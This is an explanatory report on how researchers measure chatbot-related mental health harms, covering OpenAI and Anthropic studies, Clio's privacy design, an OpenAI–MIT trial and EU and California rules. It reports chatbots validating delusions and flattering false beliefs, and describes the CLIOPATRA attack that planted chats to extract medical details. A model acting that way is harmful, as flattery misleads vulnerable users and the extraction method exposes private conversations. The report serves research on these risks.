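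OpenAI may have had no earlier figures to publish. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators had looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company could still apply its current classifier to older conversations, including the 20 million it still has from the copyright suit. At a rate of 0.01%, even a million messages would contain about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania.

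OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can have a large effect on the result. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions, its tools and the people who use ChatGPT will all change. These are good reasons to distrust a small rise or fall, and also to publish error rates. OpenAI could deal with changes in its tools by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample and reporting both results.

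OpenAI has apparently not published a new estimate of the share of users in crisis since October 2025. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a total of 900 million weekly users and describes new safety features. The total had passed one billion by September, when OpenAI released *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots reply. At the October 2025 rates, a billion users would include 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. But both the models and the users have changed since then, so these figures are not estimates for 2026.

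In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). It also said that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or left within five minutes (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Some would have stopped anyway, so to know whether the reminders worked, OpenAI would have to compare these teenagers with similar ones who saw no reminder.

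Outsiders can test for missed cases without seeing anyone's logs by writing conversations whose content they already know. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, did this for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents to such conversations, but the testers received no alerts from these accounts.

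OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active, and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The alerts may use a different system from the one behind the October 2025 estimates, so the test does not supply the missing recall figure. Testers could settle the dispute over timing by sending the first message from each account only after OpenAI confirms that its link is active.

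## Anthropic's automated analysis of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published much more than OpenAI about how it counts conversations. Its main tool, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), uses language models to find patterns in large samples of conversations, so researchers can study them without reading anyone's chats.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

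1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
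5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group.

Suppose Mara, the invented bookkeeper, asks Claude about the numbers in her invoices. The first model might write that the user wanted to know what repeating numbers mean. An analyst would see a group called "Interpret repeating numbers and signs", but only if many other people had asked something similar.

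These limits apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

### Tests of accuracy

Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with the model's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary omitted some of the user's requests. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, so a summary should include a question about suicide methods but might leave out despair that someone mentions while writing a cover letter.

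The team also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, and it assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20. On a second set about troubling subjects, such as dangerous home medical procedures, it assigned 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that something is absent.

The descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they were. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Clio's instructions slightly favour groups that "clearly describe harmful behavior". If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a problem even when there was none. Anthropic advises them to include a "nothing notable" option.

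### What can still leak

In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic's automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The checker, a language model, was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private details in those examples were fictional ones that the team had inserted.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. They planted their own chats to make the system reveal information from a target's chat. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked on fewer chats when the sample was larger, but the automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

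Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and planted chats would have to be randomly selected and pass human review. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from group descriptions it planned to publish, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover outside researchers, or people they know, who learn a study's design in advance.

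They also argue that layers of filters are not enough without a formal guarantee, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one chat. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. For most users, a description of a large group is probably much safer than a released chat history with names removed, but nobody has shown how small the remaining risk is.

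### Support, advice and companionship

In a study published in June 2025, Anthropic found that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of Claude conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, according to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports a sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 13 days in April, so 2.9% is about 130,000 conversations.

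The study counted personal exchanges that Anthropic described as "motivated by emotional or psychological needs", so it measured what people wanted from the conversation, not whether they were ill or harmed. In a check of 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, Claude and human raters agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time.

In a separate check, Claude judged which conversations mattered emotionally to the user, and 14% of those fell outside the study's categories. Many were requests for medical information or dream interpretation, which the researchers had excluded on purpose. Mara's first questions about her invoices might also have fallen outside the 2.9%, because they appear to be about bookkeeping.

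The researchers also found that supportive conversations usually ended in a slightly more positive tone than they began. But they had told the model to judge only how people expressed themselves, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. A conversation in which a suicidal person grew calm after settling on a plan could therefore count as an improvement.

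In 2026 Anthropic found that about 6% of one million conversations sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan. This isn't comparable to the earlier, much lower figure because it includes questions about careers and personal finance.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly for conversations that might harm people. They studied 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 on three scales:

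| Level | Beliefs | Values | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | Claude helps users work out their own values | Users make their own decisions |
| Mild | Claude lets minor errors pass | Users sometimes ask for a moral opinion | Users seek direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Users regularly ask Claude what is right or wrong | Users hand over some significant decisions |
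| Severe | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | Users systematically leave moral judgement to Claude | Users hand over many decisions across their lives |

These ratings measure potential for harm. If Claude tells a user that her invoices contain hidden messages, the conversation can count as severe even if she doesn't believe it. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000.

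The researchers separately looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted values. Some users had ended relationships or lost money, and most users with distorted beliefs still held them.

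The researchers describe about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. About 720 of these (0.048% of all conversations), or roughly 10%, distorted someone's beliefs. Dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% of conversations with severe potential gives 63%, but that isn't the share of severe conversations that distorted beliefs, because the 0.048% also includes conversations with moderate potential.

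Sharma and colleagues think the observed rates are probably minimums, since people may never return to tell Claude what happened. But false alarms could also make the rates too high. If the model wrongly marked 5% of the 7,200 conversations, those errors would account for 360 of the 720. The team had adjusted the model's instructions until they worked on a handful of real examples, which is too few to rule out that error rate. Some of these people may also have held the belief before they opened Claude.

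The model also rated users' vulnerability. It found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and it rated vulnerable users' conversations as having more potential for harm. This may be because vulnerable people are easier to influence, but the same model made both ratings and may have rated Claude's replies as more harmful when the user seemed distressed.

### How well the ratings were checked

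To validate the main ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for risk factors such as vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe". Mistaking moderate for severe also counts as within one level, although the severe rates depend on that distinction.

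The 50 conversations came from feedback that users had sent to Anthropic, and the team deliberately included many severe ones. This sample therefore cannot be used to estimate the false positive rate in ordinary traffic, which is needed to correct these figures, as it is for OpenAI's. In another test, the small model that screened conversations discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have classed as moderate or severe, so the published rates miss some cases.

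### The rise over time and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study trends the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm stayed below 10% but rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started sending feedback. Better models could also raise the share by giving people fewer technical errors to complain about. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying. If the other 960 fall to 480, the same 40 conversations make up 7.7% of the total instead of 4%.

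Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when there were signs that Claude had distorted their beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that Claude had distorted users' actions, since many of these users had expressed regret. Training a chatbot only to win approval could therefore make it more likely to flatter false beliefs. But few people rate their chats, and the ratings do not show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful reply.

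### Why a rate per conversation is not a rate per person

Suppose that Mara and Ben, an invented teacher who plans his lessons with Claude, are the only two users. The table shows three possible weeks:

| | Mara's flagged conversations | Ben's flagged conversations | Share of conversations | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Mara has flagged chats | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 25% | 50% |
| Both have flagged chats | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 100% |
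| Mara uses one long chat all week | 1 of 1 | 0 of 20 | 4.8% | 50% |

The first two weeks have the same rate per conversation, but twice as many people are affected in the second. In the third, Mara's week may be just as bad as in the first, yet the rate per conversation is only a fifth as high because she never opened a new chat. In general:

Share of people = share of conversations × average conversations per person ÷ average flagged conversations per affected person

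Suppose the average Claude user has ten conversations a week. At the 0.076% rate, 0.76% of users would be affected that week if each affected person had one severe conversation. If the affected people were heavy users with 50 severe conversations each, the share would be 0.015%. The share of users affected could therefore differ fiftyfold depending on how severe conversations are distributed among them.

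Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. One person can have several of these conversations, so the number of people involved may be smaller. The estimate assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and Claude's users.

The per-user averages in the June 2025 study cannot show how many conversations of a given kind people really had, because a random sample catches only some of each person's chats. No category in the sample averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, and Anthropic concludes from this that a few heavy users did not drive the results, though it adds that heavy users may exist. But if the sample took one conversation in 100 (an invented fraction), and everyone in a category had 20 such conversations, the people who appeared in the sample would still average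 only 1.1 each.

### Spirals spread over weeks

A delusional spiral can be visible within one long chat, and in most of the groups that Sharma and colleagues describe under distorted beliefs, the beliefs grew during the conversation. But the researchers rated each transcript separately, so they could not follow someone who started a new chat every night.

Their scale also depends partly on how often a problem recurs within a conversation. If Claude flatters Mara's theory 20 times in one chat, the repetition can raise that chat's rating, but if it does so once in each of 20 chats, many of them may be rated mild. A single reply that confirms a dangerous delusion can still be rated severe, but a user's beliefs may worsen gradually without any such reply.

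Signs of harm can similarly appear in a different chat from their cause. Mara might tell Claude in April that she regrets stopping her tablets in March. The bad reply would be in the March chat and her regret in the April one, so a sample from a single week would include at most one of them.

Anthropic could get closer to a rate per person by sampling accounts and rating every conversation in each account over several months. It could then publish the share of accounts with repeated or worsening signs, without any of the conversation text.

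### Whether users should have been asked

Researchers can use Clio without any stranger having to read about a person's marriage or suicidal thoughts, an intrusion that most other methods involve. It also spares staff from reading distressing chats. The protection is incomplete, since employees read 200 conversations to test the original system. In the two later studies, people checked the labels only on conversations that users had shared. This was more respectful, but those conversations may differ from ordinary ones.

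Anthropic did not ask users for individual consent to these particular studies, but it notifies them on a privacy page that it uses Clio to study broad patterns and may publish the results. This approach is similar to Lifeline Australia's. In some other research, such as Anthropic's interview studies, people choose whether to take part, and Anthropic may then combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

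Anthropic justifies not asking users for consent each time by arguing that the research benefits the public and would be hard to do otherwise. Testing before release cannot anticipate everything people will do with a chatbot, and human reviewers could not read millions of messages a day. Anthropic also argues that sharing no data "leaves the world navigating this technological change blind". Asking for consent could also bias the sample, as it could in research on a crisis line.

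Critics who accept that the research is useful can still object to how much users and readers must take on trust. Annamalai and colleagues think Anthropic promises more privacy than its filters can guarantee. Outsiders also cannot read the 1.5 million conversations to check Claude's labels, and running the published instructions on other logs would not reveal a mistake in the original count. Claude was also evaluating its own company's models, which raises the same doubt as GPT-5.1's scoring of OpenAI models in *DelusionEval*. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that studies by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions, and describes a pilot in which outside groups chose the questions.

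Sharma and colleagues published findings that reflect badly on Claude, including that worrying conversations became more common over time and received high ratings from users. This makes it less likely that Anthropic hid bad news, but it does not make the labels more accurate. Independent clinicians could check the labels on conversations that users agree to share, including some that Claude labeled harmless.

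The case for counting conversations without users' consent is reasonably good when the result is a broad pattern and nobody follows an individual. It is weaker for a study that could detect a user's gradual decline, because Anthropic would have to link months of that person's most private conversations. For that kind of study, Anthropic should ask people first and report how many refuse.

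## The OpenAI–MIT study and outside access to company data

In March 2025 OpenAI published two linked studies with the MIT Media Lab. In one, OpenAI analysed ChatGPT traffic and surveyed users. In the other, the two organisations ran a four-week randomised trial. The researchers say they "did not directly study vulnerable users", but the collaboration is the fullest example of a chatbot company working with academics on users' emotional well-being.

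### The traffic analysis and survey

The first study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day in late 2024, the researchers added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept them in it until the study ended. A random sample of other voice users served as a comparison.

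A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues. It first applied five broad labels, such as loneliness and dependence. If one fitted, the model checked for related details, such as whether the user sought comfort or the chatbot used a pet name. No one at OpenAI read the conversations. The team tested the labels on only a small set of examples and treats the results as descriptions of general patterns.

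Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues than those of the comparison group. The researchers also looked at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most of them rarely or never triggered a given label, but a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group.

OpenAI also followed each power user for up to three months, which Anthropic could not do with its samples of separate conversations. For most people, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell, but for a few it rose. Because people joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use, some of the falls may be a return to normal. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the rises.

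The survey was a pop-up with 11 questions, such as whether the user considered ChatGPT a friend. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. It appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, where Advanced Voice Mode had started. OpenAI matched the answers to the conversation labels, but only about 400 people had completed the survey and had enough conversations in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations. This suggests the labels detect something real, but it does not show how many emotional conversations they miss.

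Phang and colleagues report IRB approval and informed consent for the trial but not for the traffic analysis, which they say followed OpenAI's data policy. They believe users should opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, and the traffic analysis did not change how ChatGPT responded to users. But answering a pop-up survey does not imply consent to having the answers linked to months of conversations, so a survey like this should ask for that permission separately.

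### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. The researchers recruited English-speaking American adults through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and paid them $100 for completing the study. Participants received new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

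The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or topics of their choice. This made nine groups, each with at least 99 people at the end of the study.

Participants explicitly agreed to have their answers and conversations analyzed. OpenAI removed identifying details before it passed the text and audio to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the team watched for extreme use but found none.

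Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts other parts of life). The table shows differences in points on each scale after four weeks. The first three columns of results adjust for time spent with the chatbot. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

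| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
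| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

These differences are small. The largest, 0.11 points, is about 15% of the standard deviation in people's early dependence scores. The advantages of voice also faded with heavier use. Among people who used the chatbot longest each day, those with the neutral voice tended to have less human contact and more problematic use than those with text.

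On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but had slightly less contact with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers cannot tell whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as holidays or the time of year.

### What random assignment can and cannot establish

Comparing the two studies shows why random assignment matters. In an early sample of ordinary traffic, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations contained more emotional cues overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Someone who saw only the traffic data could easily have concluded that using voice made conversations more emotional.

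Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the version of ChatGPT they received. But the main results also adjust for time spent, which the version affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have been lonelier to begin with. Comparing the whole groups without adjusting for time would avoid this problem. The researchers also had to estimate time spent in text chats from the messages, so the adjustment may work less well for text than for voice.

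The "starting" scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week. If a version of ChatGPT made people dependent within days, the analysis would treat part of that effect as dependence they had before the study.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study. The study excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, returned a main survey late or did not keep to the assigned version. Someone who stopped because the conversations were upsetting would therefore not be in the results. If more people left one version than another for this reason, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

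The link between heavy use and loneliness is weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions, because the study did not assign people to different amounts of ChatGPT use. Participants who had less human contact at the start went on to use it slightly more. Researchers could test the effect of time by randomly assigning people different daily limits and asking another group to go without a chatbot for a month.

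Researchers could learn little about rare crises from even a perfect trial of this size. If participants had shown signs of psychosis or mania at the weekly rate that OpenAI later estimated for all users, 0.07%, then on average fewer than one of the 981 would have shown them in a given week. If researchers had looked for such signs and found none, the true rate among people like these participants could still have been as high as 0.3%, which would be 2.4 million people in a service with 800 million users.

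Suppose researchers wanted to know whether one version of ChatGPT doubled the weekly rate from 0.07% to 0.14%. They would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Paying each person $100 would cost $6.8 million. Volunteers who can keep up a daily task for a month are also probably less likely than other users to be in crisis. The volunteers' average score for problematic use after the first week was 1.20, close to the lowest possible score of 1.

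### The case for and against partnerships

Only a company can do some of this research. OpenAI could identify the 1,000 heaviest voice users each day, whereas a study that relies on donated chat logs might recruit a few of them at best. OpenAI could also change how the chatbot behaved in the real app. A company can link conversations to the model version, the hidden instructions and the amount of use, most of which outsiders lack.

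Each paper lists four OpenAI employees among its eleven authors, but the MIT researchers had much less control over the traffic analysis than over the trial. OpenAI's staff analysed the traffic, and the MIT researchers advised only on the survey questions. In the trial, both teams worked on the design and analysis, and MIT received the conversations. Outsiders can therefore have more confidence in the trial, because people from both organisations handled the evidence, whereas only OpenAI could check the labels on the 3 million conversations in the traffic analysis.

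A company can also influence a partnership through the choice of question, by agreeing to many honest studies but never to the one that matters most to its critics. The trial tested which voice and which topics went with better outcomes, which is useful to a company designing a voice product, but it did not test whether people would be better off without ChatGPT. Nothing suggests OpenAI prevented that comparison, and the researchers list its absence as a limitation.

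Academics may also soften their conclusions because they need the company's data for their next paper. The Center for Humane Technology warns that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill might "think twice before publishing unflattering results". It adds that a company may be reluctant to open its data if its competitors keep theirs closed, because it alone would then get the bad publicity.

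The OpenAI–MIT papers report unwelcome findings, including the link between heavy use and loneliness. The researchers had also registered the trial's main questions in advance, so they could not quietly replace them after seeing the results. Both facts are evidence that OpenAI did not suppress bad news in the trial, but they don't rule out that other proposed studies never started.

In 2021 Facebook apologised to academics for giving them data that left out about half of its American users. In a separate project on the 2020 US election, academics took no money from the company and had the final say over their papers, but Facebook employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission".

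Companies and universities could reduce these risks by publishing their agreements. Each agreement should guarantee access for a fixed period, whatever the results, and limit the company's changes before publication to correcting errors and protecting privacy. An independent funder could choose the academics and pay them. A second team should also be able to rerun the analysis, because half the data could be missing without anyone noticing, even under a well-written contract.

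### Whether Article 40 reaches ChatGPT

With a legal right of access, the company would no longer choose which researchers see its data. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, includes such a right in Article 40. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot to face the law's strictest rules. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that the threshold for this designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

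OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore cannot yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT data from OpenAI.

Once the rules apply, researchers will be able to request internal data under Article 40(4) to study "systemic risks", which include harm to users' mental well-being, or to check whether OpenAI is doing enough about them. A national regulator, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán in ChatGPT's case, vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. OpenAI may ask for changes to a request that threatens its security or trade secrets, but it cannot choose the researchers.

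It is less clear whether researchers will be able to study ordinary conversations. According to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can both chat and search the web, and OpenAI did not contest this. But Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation largely excludes conversations. For example, a request for a list of election candidates should fall under the law, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not.

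Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks the law requires OpenAI to assess along with those of the designated service. They also note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Snapchat precedent supports narrower coverage, because the Commission designated its social network but not its private messaging. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* treats the question as open. The media lawyer Tobias Mast noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the Commission had still not published the decision itself two days after the announcement.

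The outcome matters a great deal for research on delusions. Suppose Mara, the invented bookkeeper, asks ChatGPT what 4:44 means, and it searches the web and links to a page on numerology. She then asks whether the number is a message for her, and it says yes without searching. Under the narrow reading, researchers might get the first exchange but not the second, the one that could harm her.

If the wide reading prevails, researchers could use Article 40 to request facts missing from OpenAI's estimate, including the number of accounts studied, the classifier's error rates, and how often the same accounts showed signs of crisis over several months. The Commission's detailed rules also mention the results of tests of new features as data researchers may request. Such tests often give random groups of users different versions, so they could show whether a change in ChatGPT altered people's behaviour.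 Researchers could not get medical outcomes this way, because OpenAI does not hold them. They would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to handle conversations about health.

Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives a wider range of researchers, including some at non-profits, access to publicly available data, but this will help little with ChatGPT because most of its conversations are private. OpenAI must also pay for yearly independent audits, though Olaizola Rosenblat points out that companies choose their own auditors.

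### Reports required by California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was signed in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. As enacted, the law requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

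These reports would give researchers a regular figure from several companies, which they now lack. But the law requires companies to report the number of referrals, not the number of people referred. A company that reports 12 million referrals might have referred 12 million people once, or one million people 12 times each. Researchers would also need the total number of users to turn either figure into a rate.

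The count also depends on how readily a chatbot shows a helpline message. If a company made its software more sensitive, its referrals could double even though its users were no more distressed. A company that missed most suicidal messages would report a misleadingly low number. The reports would be much more useful if they also gave the number of active users, the number of different people referred, and the software's precision and recall on a shared test.

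New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts but does not require an annual count. A researcher could use the law to check that a company has a procedure, but not to learn how often the company uses it.

### Sending questions to the data

The Center for Humane Technology proposes a system in which researchers send questions to AI companies and receive only the answers. The proposal is based on the Sentinel System of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks the safety of medicines already on sale. Hospitals and insurers keep their own patient records in a common format, so the FDA can send the same program to each and combine the results without collecting the records.

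Researchers might ask OpenAI, Google and Anthropic how many chatbot accounts showed signs of suicidal planning in March, and how many of those did so again in April. If every company used the same definitions and the same classifier, researchers could compare rates across companies and see how often crises persist. Each company could also run the classifier on the same set of invented conversations to measure the classifier's errors.

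This would protect privacy better than copying millions of chats to a university, but answers can still reveal secrets. Someone might ask how many users in a town are suicidal, then ask again excluding 29-year-old bookkeepers. If the second number were one lower, it could reveal that Mara is suicidal. The system would need to withhold small counts and limit overlapping questions. Researchers would also need an auditor to confirm that each company had run the program on all of its data.

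The comparison with medicines is limited because an insurer often knows both that a patient received a drug and that the patient later went into hospital, while a chatbot company knows only about the conversations. A query system could therefore count signs of crisis but couldn't show who recovered unless someone linked the accounts to health records. It would also need the companies' cooperation. For medicines, Congress ordered the FDA in 2007 to develop ways to monitor drug safety using records like those insurers hold.

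### A standing group of volunteers

The other proposal is a large store of donated conversations, which would not depend on the companies' goodwill. The Center for Humane Technology points to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers from any country use the data. A chatbot version could collect volunteers' conversations as they happen, along with regular surveys and, with permission, health records.

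Its main advantage over earlier donation studies would be that people would join before anyone knew whether a chatbot would harm them, so researchers could compare those who became ill with similar people who did not. It would need to be very large, because at OpenAI's estimated rate only three or four of 5,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, compared with about 350 of half a million.

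Studying such a group could show the order of events and provide a comparison group, but it would not give a reliable rate for all users. In UK Biobank, for example, only about 5.5% of the people invited took part, and they were healthier than the general population.

An archive of donated chats could release them only for uses their donors had agreed to. The European Genome-phenome Archive, another of the Center's models, applies this rule to the genetic and health data it stores. A chat donor could permit research on suicide but refuse commercial use, a choice that Crisis Text Line's users never had.

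Companies could help researchers measure who is missing from studies that rely on volunteers. If OpenAI invited a random sample of users to join a study, it could publish summary figures comparing those who accepted with those who refused, including their hours of use and how often its classifier flagged them. Researchers would then know whether people with signs of crisis were more or less likely to volunteer, and could adjust their estimates without reading the conversations of those who refused.

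## Harm reports and psychiatric records

A large group of volunteers would take years to build, but two other sources already exist: written accounts from people who say a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, and the notes psychiatric staff keep on their patients. Unlike most chat logs, both describe what happened to people outside the chat, but they rarely include the conversations themselves.

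### 185 reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, the support group that also passed chat logs to the Stanford team, runs a web form for reporting harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses submitted between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. They removed duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 of 137 first-hand reports and 90 of 100 second-hand ones. Parents, siblings and children wrote 40 of the second-hand reports, and partners wrote 27.

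The group removed identifying details before sending the reports to King's College London, where an ethics committee had approved the study. People had written to a support group, though, not a research project, and someone whose partner filled in the form may not know the report exists. The group's chief executive is a co-author of the paper, but the King's researchers coded and analyzed the reports independently.

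Two raters with clinical experience read each report. They marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled disagreements. The results include only features marked as present.

The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 persecution and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the writer described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Across all the reports, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four second-hand reports described a suicide, and only eight reports described a recovery.

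These figures are shares of people who chose to fill in a form about harm. Someone whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would have had no reason to look for the form.

### How far the raters agreed

The raters agreed best on concrete events. Kappa was 1.00 for death by suicide, 0.80 for loss of sleep and 0.74 for hospital admission. It was 0.52 for delusions and for whether the chatbot had validated beliefs, because raters often can't tell from a short account how firmly the person held a belief or whether they doubted it. The first two raters coded delusions differently in about 54 of the 185 reports, so the total of 102 depends a good deal on the third rater. Some of those disagreements, such as between "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent", would not have changed the total.

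Two of the paper's percentages bear on whether chatbots harm people who were previously well, and both need care. The raters judged that 44.9% of reports described the first appearance of a mental illness, but their agreement on this was limited (kappa = 0.35). The paper also gives 32.4% as the share of people with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form for second-hand reports did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the figure for first-hand reports, 54.7%, is a better guide.

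### What users and relatives noticed

| Feature coded as present | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First appearance of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
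| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

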